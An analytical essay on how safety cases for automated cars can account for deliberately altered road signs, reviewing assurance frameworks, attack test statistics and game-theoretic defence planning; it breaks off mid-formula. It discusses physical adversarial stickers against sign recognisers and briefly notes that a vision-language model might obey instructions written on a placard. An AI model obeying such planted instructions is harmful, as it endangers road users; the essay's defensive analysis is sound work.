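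The Yaris demonstration was carried out by people who wanted privacy and announced what they were doing, so a safety case would be wrong to cite it as an attack on road users. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes four levels for how concrete an AI security threat is, from theory unconnected to any application up to a vulnerability that someone has exploited in practice. Sign attacks have moved well past theory in tests on production cars, but they have not reached the top level because there is no known case of malicious use.

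The project still matters for the ratings because a person who can buy a finished pattern needs neither months of work nor an expert, so TARA's scores for time and expertise fall to almost zero. TechSpot reports that the model now produces new patterns every minute, and noRecognition makes patterns for clothing. Hiding a car from a camera is a different task from hiding a stop sign, but the same kind of trial and error could work on signs.

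A wrapped car could also endanger other people even if its owner means no harm. The pattern is meant to stop software from recognising the car as a vehicle, which an automated car behind it needs to do. It is unknown whether a wrap that barely defeated one camera would affect a car's detector, and radar would probably still pick up the vehicle. But an analyst who counts only people trying to cause a crash would leave this case out.

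### Why not just remove the sign?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make the best-known objection to taking sign attacks seriously in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Someone who wants cars to crash at a junction can knock the stop sign over, put a bag over it, or cover it with a picture of another sign. This already happens, takes no expertise, and works from every distance and angle, in any light. Subtle stickers take much more effort and may not transfer to the car. Hamon and Junklewitz accept this reasoning and consider an attack unlikely if an easier method gives the same result.

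Gilmer and colleagues also point out that a self-driving car must cope safely with signs blown over by the wind and junctions where a stop sign is missing, even if nobody tampers with signs. They doubt that anyone should want a recogniser that resists tiny malicious changes but does worse on ordinary signs.

For an attacker who wants any crash at all, removing a stop sign is quicker than putting stickers on it to fool a recogniser. The stickers may last longer, because the sign still works for human drivers. It may stay up for months, whereas a driver may report a missing sign within hours. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a subtle attack can offer deniability and take longer to detect. How much this helps the attacker depends on the traffic. If 1,000 cars a day use the crossroads and one in fifty has the vulnerable recogniser, a sign that is missing for one day affects 1,000 cars, and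 the stickers need 50 days to affect as many.

Stickers make more sense than removing the sign for an attacker who wants only machines to fail. The San Francisco activists who put cones on the bonnets of driverless cars had this aim, since a human driver can get out and remove the cone. Someone with a grudge against one manufacturer might want its cars to run stop signs while every other car stops. This selectiveness also changes how a failure looks in a safety case. A car that runs a stickered sign has clearly done worse than a competent human, but this isn't clear when the sign is missing, because the human may drive through the junction too.

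Another common reply is that one design works on a whole fleet. Once someone has found stickers that work on a popular model, anyone can print the file, and every copy will work about as well as the first on every car with that recogniser. But an attacker still has to visit every sign, just as a person with a spanner would, so copycats seem a more realistic worry than a single attacker covering a city. Hamon and Junklewitz say that an attack at scale would change their analysis substantially, but one of the routes they describe, remote access to the vehicles or the maker's servers, is ordinary hacking.

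The objection also applies much better to hiding attacks than to appearing attacks, because removing a sign cannot make a car detect a 5 km/h limit on a motorway. An attacker could put up a stolen sign instead, but human drivers would see it too, whereas Ma and colleagues' posters mainly fool machines.

Gilmer and colleagues are probably right that a car will meet far more missing signs than signs with malicious stickers, and a maker with a limited budget should deal with missing signs first. If the car can stop at a junction whose sign is missing, an attacker gains little by hiding the sign with a sticker. But a safety case has to cover the total risk, and the existence of an easier attack does not reduce the risk from a harder one. To dismiss the defeater about altered signs on these grounds, a maker would need evidence that the car stops when the sign is missing, and a separate argument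 for signs that the car misreads or detects where there are none.

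## How do published safety cases argue about deliberate manipulation?

Published safety arguments for learned perception cover rain, fog, blocked views and gaps in training data in detail, but contain very little about attackers. Of five templates and worked examples published between 2019 and 2025, none includes a complete argument that a car stays acceptably safe when someone has deliberately altered a sign. The five documents take four approaches to attackers, and some combine several: excluding attackers by assumption, treating an attack as a lack of robustness, leaving it to security specialists, or relying on the rest of the vehicle to prevent harm.

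### Leaving attackers out

A maker can exclude attackers openly by stating an assumption. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, describe a perception model's task as a contract, an idea that Burton and two co-authors had proposed in 2017. The contract has this form:

for every input *i* that satisfies *A*(*i*), the output *M*(*i*) satisfies the guarantee *G*

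Here *M* is the trained model, *A* is a list of assumptions about where and how the car drives, and the guarantee *G* might be "reports every stop sign within 80 metres". No realistic model meets its guarantee every time, so the claim in the safety case is only that *M* meets *G* with high enough probability.

The maker excludes attackers by adding the assumption "nobody has altered the sign to fool the model" to *A*. The guarantee then no longer covers altered signs, although the car may still encounter them. Burton and colleagues therefore require a separate argument that the assumptions hold where the car will operate. The maker would have to show that altered signs are too rare to matter, and nobody has the data to show this.

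When a safety case states an assumption openly, readers can at least see what would invalidate the case. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, warns that an argument can lose credibility when its assumptions stop holding. The company may then have to withdraw the system or restrict its use until it has a new argument. If a manufacturer had assumed that nobody alters signs, a single confirmed attack could reopen the safety case for every car that uses the same sign recogniser.

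More often, safety cases exclude manipulation without saying so. Paterson and colleagues derive their stop-sign requirements in a worked example of AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York for building the safety case of a learned component. In AMLAS, engineers take safety requirements from the vehicle-level analysis, turn them into measurable requirements on the model, and show that the model meets them. They explicitly assume that the vehicle-level analysis has correctly identified the component's requirements. If that analysis left out altered signs, the component team can complete all six stages without finding the omission.

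The robustness requirement doesn't cover deliberate manipulation. The model must stay accurate under varied conditions, which domain experts choose to cover situations the car is likely to meet. In the stop-sign example, the detector must score at least 0.90 on a standard measure that combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. The experts' settings for the weather, the light and the state of the sign make 1,728 combinations, but none includes a pattern chosen to fool the model.

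Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS must be combined with guidance on the safety of the whole system, such as ISO 21448. But ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so a maker that uses both could still overlook the threat of an altered sign. Borg and colleagues, for example, applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. Any safety case that uses AMLAS depends on the same assumption about the vehicle-level analysis.

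Attacks would fit well into the final test data in AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues want these data to be challenging and collected with "an adversarial mindset" by people independent of the developers. Their examples are natural conditions, such as fog combined with a partly hidden sign in poor light, but a tester could reasonably add stickers computed to fool the model. The maker would first have to decide which attackers to imitate, and AMLAS gives no guidance on that.

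*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different problem, which is that safety cases often have a claim about crashes at the top and a claim about detection rates at the bottom, with no argument connecting them. It offers a template to connect the two. For each dangerous situation, engineers multiply how often the situation arises, how often the perception errors that matter occur in it, and how often those errors lead to a crash. They then add up the results, plus an allowance for situations that nobody has listed.

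Salay and colleagues also break down the error rate by conditions that affect perception, such as weather, lighting and the colour of objects. They suggest taking the frequency of these conditions from weather bureaus and vehicle sales statistics. A deliberately altered sign would fit into the template as another condition, but no comparable source could supply its frequency.

The allowance for unlisted situations has a similar problem. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on an American catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6% for everything else. They point out that this assumes data on crashes caused by humans also apply to automated cars. The assumption clearly fails for altered signs, because people can usually read a sign with computed stickers on it. Past crashes therefore contain almost no information about how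 often such stickers would cause an automated car to crash.

Some arguments are too general for a reader to tell whether anyone considered attackers. Salay and colleagues describe the public framework of the self-driving company Aurora as a tree of general claims, and quote "The systems engineering process is appropriate for safety critical design" as typical of its most detailed level. A company could support that claim without ever testing an altered sign.

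### Treating an attack as a lack of robustness

Burton and colleagues list adversarial perturbations among the reasons a trained model may perform badly, along with rare situations and differences between the training computer and the one in the car. In their view, the model has come to rely on image features that are irrelevant to the task. If engineers can show that small irrelevant changes don't alter the model's output, attacks that depend on such changes should fail.

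Burton and colleagues discuss deliberate manipulation and sensor noise together, so a safety engineer only has to test whether the recogniser copes with a change, not determine whether someone intended it.

The reasoning works only if the changes engineers test resemble those an attacker would make. Burton and colleagues provide a good way to check this, although they designed it for performance evidence in general. They ask whether a test method could find the relevant faults, whether its measurements relate to performance on the road, whether its samples are representative, and whether the results extend to untested inputs.

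Burton and colleagues apply these questions to a method that exhaustively searches a region around one image for any change that would alter the model's answer. The method is good at finding faults inside that region, but the result holds only for the starting images. Its relation to overall performance is unclear, and they found no clear way to extend it to all the images a car might encounter. Stickers may also fall outside a region defined by small changes, because they change a few patches of the image a great deal.

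Ordinary test sets do worse, and Burton and colleagues consider them poorly suited to finding robustness problems. One of their experiments helps explain why. They trained a network to detect pedestrians and looked for *feature maps*, internal layers of the network's calculations, that responded to the lower half of the body. They then masked the lower half of the pedestrians in 383 street images from Munich. One feature map was active for 84.6% of the unmasked pedestrians but only 5% of the masked ones. A count of missed pedestrians would not have revealed what the network was relying on, and an attacker who discovered it would know which part of the image to disturb.

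Bloomfield and colleagues also studied proofs that small changes to an input cannot alter a model's output. They concluded that such proofs add limited confidence and that the risks from the changes were "in practice very small" for uses such as autonomous vehicles. That is plausible for random noise, but it would be a mistake to apply it to altered signs. Morgulis and colleagues and McAfee had already fooled production cars with such signs when Bloomfield and colleagues published their templates in February 2021.

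*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* also places attacks under robustness. One sub-claim covers development measures to reduce weaknesses in the model, such as choosing training settings that make it less vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Another refers to a method for analysing the risk of misclassification under attack. Neither specifies what the attacker can do. Higher in the argument, the paper defines "acceptably safe" as a sufficiently low failure rate, weighted by how often each input occurs.

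That definition is where the robustness argument is weakest. Burton and colleagues turn their contract around to give testers a goal:

find an input *i* that satisfies *A*(*i*) but for which *M*(*i*) violates *G*

Even if a model has become more robust on average, an attacker needs only one printable design that fools it. To rule out such a design, the system's maker would need evidence that a capable person had searched hard for one and failed.

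### Passing the problem to security

Bloomfield and colleagues come closest to naming the problem. They held two workshops in the summer of 2020 where engineers looked for defeaters, or reasons to doubt their templates. The resulting list for systems with safety monitors includes "Adversarial/threat model not defined or appropriate". In the column for possible solutions, they write that security-informed safety is outside the scope of their guidance. For a related defeater, that nobody has considered how security and safety interact, they refer the reader to PAS 11281, a British specification on how security affects safety in connected vehicles.

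These safety cases allow for the possibility of attackers. Their hypothetical vehicles, which carry equipment or conduct surveillance for the armed forces, may operate near "non-friendly actors" and should be reasonably resilient to attack. Anyone who deploys such a vehicle may need to analyze the threats further for the specific location before deciding whether to use it.

Under this division of labour, the safety case is supposed to show that the car is safe when nobody interferes with it, and a security case that interference is rare or ineffective enough for the car to be safe overall. This works only if the security case covers altered signs, which is doubtful if its writers look for a compromised component or message. PAS 11281 is about connected vehicles and their surroundings, and a painted metal sign has no network connection.

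The security team must also give the safety team a result it can use. The safety engineers need to know how often the car would miss the sign, from what distance and in which conditions, and they can't work that out from an attack rating such as "medium feasibility". They may then take the existence of a security case as evidence that someone has dealt with the problem.

Even so, listing an unresolved defeater is better than omitting it. A reviewer who reads Bloomfield and colleagues' table can ask who defined the attacker model and where the analysis is, while a reviewer of a case built with AMLAS would have to think of those questions unprompted.

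### Relying on the rest of the vehicle

A maker may accept that someone will fool the recogniser and argue that the rest of the car will prevent harm. Bloomfield and colleagues give a detailed template for this argument, based on *guards* that monitor the learned component. An environment guard checks whether the car is in conditions the model was trained for. A health guard checks for signs of uncertainty or instability in the model, and a behaviour guard checks that inputs and outputs stay within set limits. If a guard detects a problem, conventional software slows the car, stops it or corrects its course. The guards in their example use no machine learning, so that engineers can check them by established methods.

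The argument requires a guard to detect the false report in time to act. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that a monitor may miss an error if the output stays within the permitted range, as it often does when a sign is misread. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers made a classifier read a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45", which is a normal sign type. A guard would need other evidence to detect that error, such as a map that shows a stop sign at that junction.

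The guards also give an attacker a new target. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that someone could design an input to push the model's confidence out of the allowed range and force the vehicle into a restricted mode, which they call a possible denial-of-service attack. An attacker who can't make a car run a stop sign might still be able to make it halt in the middle of the road.

Bloomfield and colleagues show how combining sensors can reduce errors. In their example, five independent sensors each have a precision and recall of 0.9, meaning that 90% of their detections are real and that they find 90% of what is there. A majority vote raises both figures to 0.991. But they require evidence that the sensors fail independently, or at least a limit on how far their failures are linked. For example, several sensors may all fail to recognise an object missing from the training data. An altered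 sign could also make several cameras fail together, since Ma and colleagues' stop-sign poster fooled six detectors besides the one they had made it for.

Salay and colleagues' case study shows how much a safety argument can depend on the assumption that detection misses are independent. A car approaches a stationary car, which its lidar detector must keep detecting. A crash becomes unavoidable only if the tracking software drops the stationary car, which takes nine missed frames in a row, and braking then stops for another five frames, about half a second. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames out of a maximum of 55. In uncrowded scenes, Salay and colleagues estimate the miss rate at no more than 6.7% per frame. If the misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is at most about one in 87,000.

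They acknowledge that the assumption fails for unusual-looking cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector saw the car in either every frame or none, the chance of a dangerous lapse would be the full 6.7%, nearly 6,000 times higher. Stickers can make an ordinary sign unusual in the same way, so a manufacturer can't assume that the benefit of tracking measured on normal objects also holds for altered ones.

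It is hard to show that a detector for unfamiliar inputs works. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* gives two reasons: nobody can define exactly which inputs count as unfamiliar, and such inputs are rare in use. Attacks add a third reason, because an attacker can try to make an altered sign look familiar to the detector.

### A worked example with two defeaters

None of these strategies is enough alone, but a maker could combine them. Suppose the maker of a driverless car for city streets claims that *altered signs do not lead to unreasonable risk*. It could support the claim with three sub-claims:

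- **Attacker claim.** The attacker model covers the people who might plausibly alter signs in that city. The evidence is a security analysis, a review of published attacks and records of tampering.
- **Recogniser claim.** Attackers within that model can rarely make the car report a wrong sign or miss a real one. The evidence is a set of drives past altered signs at normal speeds, by day and night, counting what the car finally reports.
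- **Vehicle claim.** When the car does report the wrong sign, it rarely endangers anyone. The evidence comes from a test track and a simulator, where engineers delete or falsify the reported sign and watch what the car does.

A side claim is that an altered sign can cause harm only through a false report. This is reasonable unless the car uses a vision-language model, which might follow instructions written on a placard.

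Now suppose a reviewer raises two defeaters, "the tests used old attacks" and "the attacker model is too weak". They sound alike but damage different parts of the argument:

| Sub-claim | If the tests used old attacks | If the attacker model is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker claim | Unaffected | False |
| Recogniser claim | Loses its evidence | May still be true, but covers too few attackers |
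| Vehicle claim | Holds if engineers tested every kind of false report | Fails if the stronger attacker can also fool the map or other sensors |

The complaint about old attacks weakens the evidence from the test drives, but it doesn't show that anyone can fool the car. It is worth taking seriously because the RP2 attack made Wang, Luo and colleagues' simulated car cross the stop line only after they adapted the attack to the whole vehicle.

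The top claim could still hold despite this defeater, but it would depend much more on the vehicle claim. If the tests had shown a false report on 2% of approaches to altered signs, and danger after 5% of false reports, there would be danger on 0.1% of approaches. Without the 2% figure, the maker has to allow for a false report on every approach, which raises the rate of danger to 5%.

Even that depends on how the engineers tested the vehicle. If they fed it only the errors that the old attacks had produced, both claims rest on the same outdated attacks and fail together. For example, they may have tested a sign that disappears for half a second but not one that stays hidden all the way to the junction. They could avoid this by choosing errors without regard to any known attack and including the worst errors they can think of.

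The complaint about the attacker model removes the attacker claim. Suppose the maker assumed that attackers use printed stickers in daylight, and researchers then fool the car at night with retroreflective patches. The recogniser claim may still be true as worded, since it covers only attackers within the model, but it no longer supports the top claim. A team that checks only whether each test result is still correct could easily miss this, because none of the results has changed.

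The two defeaters also need different responses. Bloomfield and colleagues give four kinds of response to doubts about a monitor: collecting more evidence, simplifying the design, narrowing the claim or changing the argument. More evidence can answer the defeater about old attacks if the maker gives a skilled team the car, a description of its defences and enough time to adapt its attacks to them. More tests with the same printed stickers can't fix a weak attacker model. The maker has to widen the model and test again, or restrict the claim, for instance by not letting the car drive at night.

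Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a *counter-case*, an argument that tries to refute the claim. This suits altered signs particularly well, because a single video could prove a counter-claim such as "someone with this car and a month to spare can make it run a stop sign". If a capable team tries and fails, that is stronger evidence for the original claim than a large number of successful drives past signs that nobody altered to fool the car.

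A reviewer can always ask whether that team was good enough. Bloomfield and colleagues meet the same problem when a panel of experts lists the doubts, since a reader may doubt the panel. They warn that pursuing every such question can make the case disproportionately complex. Eventually a named person has to accept the remaining doubt, and the record should show who did so and why.

### One safety and security case, or two?

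Many companies already have separate safety and security teams, and there are good reasons to let each write its own case. The teams have different skills. New attacks appear more often than new designs for parts such as brakes, so the security case will need more frequent updates. It may also contain working attacks that the company doesn't want every reader of the safety case to see.

Salay and colleagues' template suggests how a security argument could fit into a safety case. The template puts the perception argument in its own module, which passes a single figure up to the vehicle's safety case. If engineers replace the detector, they have to redo only some of the claims about it, and the structure above the module stays the same. A security module could work similarly. It might pass up a claim such as "attackers of this kind cause a missed stop sign on no more than this share of approaches",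 and the details of the attacks would stay inside the module.

The reason for a joint argument is that safety and security measures interfere with each other. If a guard stops the car because confidence in the camera is low, a safety engineer may see a success while a security engineer sees a denial-of-service attack. Requiring the car to detect a sign several times in a row before reporting it reduces accidental phantom signs but makes a real sign easier to hide. Bloomfield and colleagues also mention a conflict over training data, where a company might waive a security or privacy requirement to make the model safer. Separate teams could each approve their half of such a decision without noticing the harm to the other half.

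Pavlitska and colleagues take a middle course by analyzing hazards and threats in parallel. This would probably catch most conflicts between safety and security requirements, but it would not by itself produce an argument about the risk of an altered sign.

A joint safety and security argument seems better for altered signs, because the recogniser, the tracker and the brakes all affect both how easily an attack works and how much harm it does. In the worked example, the attacker model also affects all three sub-claims. A separate security case can still cover stolen keys and break-ins to the maker's servers, where the safety team has less to contribute. If a company keeps two cases, both should use the same attacker model, and one person should be responsible for the defeaters about altered signs in both.

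## Can attack tests be turned into a figure for residual risk?

Attack tests can only partly be turned into a figure for residual risk. A test can show how often a particular attack fools a particular car. Residual risk also depends on how often people attack and which attacks they choose, and attackers can read the published results before choosing. Engineers have sound methods for turning test results into a failure rate when nobody interferes with the car, so it helps to start with that case.

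### Failure rates without an attacker

Suppose a car drives past *n* stop signs and detects every one. If it misses each sign with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets past all *n* without a miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The *95% upper bound* is the value of *p* at which this probability is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large

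If the true miss rate were any higher, the chance of seeing at least one miss in a test of this length would be above 95%.

| Signs passed without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

The bound falls slowly, so it takes a great deal of driving to rule out a rare harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that American cars have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, and that one plausible target for self-driving cars is one death per billion miles. By the formula above, a maker would need about three billion miles without a death to support that target with 95% confidence. Critical aircraft systems are allowed to fail only about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that establishing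 this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

Regulators can still certify aircraft because engineers examine how the systems work as well as testing them. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that after *n* hours without a failure, test results alone give about even odds of another *n* failure-free hours. Someone who was already 95% confident that the system had no faults can expect about 10*n* more. This reasoning does not work for a learned recogniser, because nobody understands how it works well enough to be that confident. Such confidence is even harder to justify for altered signs, because published attacks are evidence that recognisers do have faults that these signs can trigger.

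The bound also holds only if the tester draws the signs at random from the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in use, and if the future resembles the past. Bloomfield and Rushby include security exposure among the things that can break the second condition. A maker can reasonably expect fog to be much the same next year, but not attacks.

### Weighting failures by how often they come up

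Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate a failure rate from two sources: the operational profile and the model's behaviour in the neighbourhood of each test image. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that every image in a cell should have the same label.
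2. Use data from operation to estimate Opᵢ, the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*.
3. Try random inputs from cell *i* to estimate λᵢ, the share that the model gets wrong.
4. Add up the results: λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

The total, λ, is the probability that the model misclassifies the next input. In a small demonstration, Dong and colleagues divided a square of data points into 62,500 cells. The plain average of the λᵢ was 0.30%, but λ was 0.49%, because the model made most of its errors where data points were most common.

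Images have far too many possible cells to check them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test only a sample of cells.

The sum is easier to follow with a few broad conditions in place of tiny cells. The figures here are invented:

| Condition | Share of approaches (Op) | Miss rate (λ) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
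| Clear day | 0.8 | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Rain or night | 0.2 | 1% | 0.20% |
| Computed stickers on the sign | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Total | 1 | | 0.28% |

The car misses every sign with computed stickers, but the maker has never found one in operation, so the third row adds nothing to the total. If someone puts these stickers on one of the ten stop signs along a commuter's route, the share in the third row rises from 0 to 0.1 for that commuter, and the total rises from 0.28% to about 10%. The attacker has left the recogniser unchanged but altered the operational profile, which the maker measured before the attack.

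The same difficulty arises inside a single cell. A model's *probabilistic robustness* is the share of inputs in a small region that it gets right. A stricter test is whether any input in the region fools the model. Dong and colleagues prefer the share, since hardly any model could pass the strict test everywhere and every practical application tolerates some risk. Their argument is convincing for sensor noise, but an attacker who has found the one pattern in a million that fools the model succeeds every time, even though λᵢ is only one in a million. An image with a sticker added may also fall outside the cell around the clean image, because a cell covers only small changes to each pixel.

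An experiment by Dong and colleagues shows that a model that is easier to attack can have a lower λ. They trained a detector for a small ground robot to find five kinds of traffic sign, then trained another on deliberately perturbed images to make it more robust. The second detector's average precision, a score that combines missed and false detections, was about 0.81, compared with 0.98 for the first. They warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness. A maker who wants the lowest λ in ordinary traffic might reasonably choose the first detector.

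### Adding the attacker to the sum

For deliberate manipulation, the risk on one approach to a sign can be written as a product:

risk = P(attempt) × P(error | attempt) × P(harm | error) × severity

Here P(attempt) is the chance that someone has altered the sign, and an error means that the car reports the wrong sign or misses the real one. Each factor needs its own kind of evidence:

| Factor | Evidence that bears on it |
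|---|---|
| P(attempt) | Records of tampering, threat analyses |
| P(error \| attempt) | Attack tests that count what the whole car reports |
| P(harm \| error) | Simulations and test-track runs with a false or missing sign |
| Severity | Crash data for the same speeds and types of junction |

Attack tests mainly help estimate the second factor, how often the car errs when a sign has been altered. Suppose that one approach in a million involves an altered sign, that the car errs on 6.67% of those, and that one error in twenty injures someone. The chance of an injury is 0.000001 × 0.0667 × 0.05, or about one in 300 million approaches. If one approach in 10,000 involves an altered sign, the chance is 100 times higher. No incident data exist to choose between these two rates of altered signs, so the result could be wrong by a factor of 100 however carefully engineers test the car.

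### The average attack or the best one?

The 6.67% is the overall success rate from the tests on production cars, in which 28 of the 30 combinations failed in all three runs. By the bound above, each of those 28 could still have a true success rate as high as 63%. The other two succeeded in all three runs, but their true success rates could be as low as 37%.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reports that the overall rate is statistically significant, but that significance cannot be calculated for a single combination because its three runs always agreed. The bound used here can be calculated even when all the runs agree. With 30 runs per combination instead of three, zero successes would lower the bound from 63% to 9.5%, but this would take 900 attack runs instead of 90, more than the researchers could carry out outdoors.

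Three drives past the same stickers on sunny afternoons are close to being one trial repeated, so the runs should not be pooled as if they were independent. On four of the five functions, all six attacks failed in all 18 runs. Treating each run as an independent trial would give an upper bound of 15%, but counting each attack once gives 39%. Even the 39% bound applies to an attack drawn at random from the same kind of published work, whereas an attacker can choose which attack to use.

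How much choice the attacker has changes the answer enormously. All of these figures come from the same 90 runs:

| What the attacker does | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Picks one of the six attacks and one of the five functions at random | 6.67% |
| Tries all six attacks on a function picked at random, and uses the best | 20% |
| Picks an attack at random for the one vulnerable stop-sign function | 33.3% |
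| Tries all six attacks and also chooses the function | 100% |

If *s*(*a*) is the success rate of attack *a*, a tester who averages over *N* attacks reports (1/*N*) Σ *s*(*a*). An attacker who can test them all first can pick the most successful one, which has a success rate of max *s*(*a*). Adding 100 useless attacks to the test would lower the average but not the maximum.

For a claim about the vulnerable car, the best known attack is the right basis for P(error | attempt). This may seem unfair to the maker, because some people will print the first design they find, and most of those designs fail. But once someone has found a working design with a borrowed car and posted it online, the 6.67% average applies to very few attackers. The average is still useful for comparing production cars in general with research models, which was the purpose of the study.

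The maximum also has a weakness, because it covers only the attacks on the list. The 0% for the other four functions means that none of the six attacks succeeded, but a seventh might. Adding attacks can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a maker who reports it has an incentive to keep the list short. A maximum is therefore hard to interpret without a record of who searched for attacks, for how long, and with what access to the car.

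### Why multiplying the factors can mislead

Terrorism analysts have argued for years about a similar formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, which several methods used to set priorities for protecting American infrastructure. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objects that the formula ignores correlations among the three factors, that the resulting risks do not add up properly, and that the scores cannot show how best to spend a defence budget. He also finds the numbers assigned to the factors subjective and ambiguous. His more basic complaint is that analysts assign probabilities to the actions of intelligent opponents when they should model how those opponents adapt.

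Multiplying the average rate of attacks by their average success rate can understate the risk when the two are correlated. Suppose half the cars in a city are model A, which the stickers always fool, and half are model B, which they never fool. Attackers know this and alter signs only on streets where A is common, so 2% of A's approaches to signs involve an altered sign and none of B's do. Across all cars, 1% of approaches involve an altered sign and the stickers fool 50% of cars, which multiplies to an error rate of 0.5%. The true rate is 1%, because only model A cars encounter the altered signs.

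An analyst can fix this example by treating the two models separately. Attackers who respond to the analysis itself are harder to deal with. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the use of probabilities for terrorism. In a passage their critics quoted, they wrote that there is "no fundamental difference" between conditioning these probabilities on current knowledge and doing so for natural or engineered systems.

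Brown and Cox (2011) answer this question with counterexamples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. In one, experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. The attacker sees the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably won't work, and chooses the third, which makes the ranking wrong. A different attacker might choose whatever the experts rank as most likely to succeed, and then any ranking would turn out to be right.

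In another of their examples, the attacker doesn't need to see the analysis. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for each of them. Since B looks better for the attacker, a conventional analysis recommends defending against B alone. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, defending against B alone saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both saves 576,000. An attacker using stickers could do this research by borrowing the right model of car and driving it past a few designs.

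Past success rates can also point in the wrong direction, as in this invented record of attacks:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

In the totals, A seems about four times as likely to succeed as B, but B works about twice as well within each group of attackers. The totals mislead because skilled attackers nearly always used A. A defender who looked only at the bottom row would strengthen defences against A and push attackers towards B, the easier attack. A manufacturer could make the same mistake by pooling expert teams' tests of stop signs with beginners' tests of speed-limit signs.

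According to Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Ezell and a co-author replied in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that methods tried on toy examples would work for real terrorism analysis. The letter also cited the saying that all models are wrong but some are useful. Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they lack, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

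Brown and Cox are right about the logic, though a counterexample does not show how often the formula misleads people in practice. The first reply is also stronger for road signs than for terrorism. A maker knows its own recogniser better than almost any attacker and can buy the same printer and run the same experiments, but it cannot know which new method someone will publish next year.

### Planning for the attacker's best response

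Cox's alternative is a *two-level optimisation*, a simple form of game theory. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that leaves the attacker with the worst best option. If *L*(*d*, *a*) is the expected loss when the defender chooses *d* and the attacker chooses *a*, and the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, the defender looks for

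min over *d* of max over *a* of *L*(*d*, *a*)

Suppose a maker can afford one of three measures. The table gives invented losses, in injuries per year, if attackers use the method at the top of the column:

| Defence | Hidden stop sign | Phantom speed limit | Attacker's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect stop-sign recognition | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Protect against phantom signs | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Partly protect both | 3 | 3 | 3 |

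An analyst who thinks that 90% of attackers will hide stop signs expects 1.5 injuries with the first defence (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6) and 3 with the third, so the analyst recommends the first. If attackers switch to phantom speed limits, the first defence allows six injuries. The two-level method selects the third defence, which allows three injuries whatever the attackers do.

This method requires a judgement about what attackers want, though not a forecast of which attack they will use. An activist who wants to stop robotaxis and a teenager who wants a funny video are not trying to maximise injuries, and planning as if they were could divert money from more common dangers. Brown and Cox recommend a related approach for a defender who is unsure what the attacker knows. The defender lists every set of attack probabilities that fits the available facts, then chooses the defence with the smallest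 worst-case expected loss across those sets.

Both approaches can help a maker choose between defences, but they don't provide the missing P(attempt), because the losses in the table depend on how many people attack.

Brown and Cox also mention that an attacker's own research can prevent an attack, a benefit that a fixed attack probability would leave out. If the attacker in their example could research both A and B, he would have a 28% chance of finding that neither works, in which case he would not attack. Good evidence that a car resists altered signs might similarly discourage people from trying, provided it doesn't also help them find the remaining weaknesses.

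### One altered sign and many cars

Failure rates for ordinary driving usually treat one car's error as independent of another's. A sticker that works breaks this assumption, because every car with the same recogniser runs the same model and sees nearly the same image. Suppose 600 such cars pass a stickered sign before anyone removes it, and the error rate is 6.67%:

| | If errors are independent | If all the cars react alike |
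|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 40 | 40 |
| Chance of no errors | Practically zero | 93.3% |
| Chance of 600 errors | Practically zero | 6.67% |

The average is the same, but in the second case the harm comes all at once or not at all. A claim about average risk leaves out this difference. A regulator would probably treat the two cases differently, since 600 cars running the same stop sign is a different kind of event from 40 scattered mistakes.

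Dependence also reduces what a maker can learn from a large fleet. If the results of *n* approaches have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

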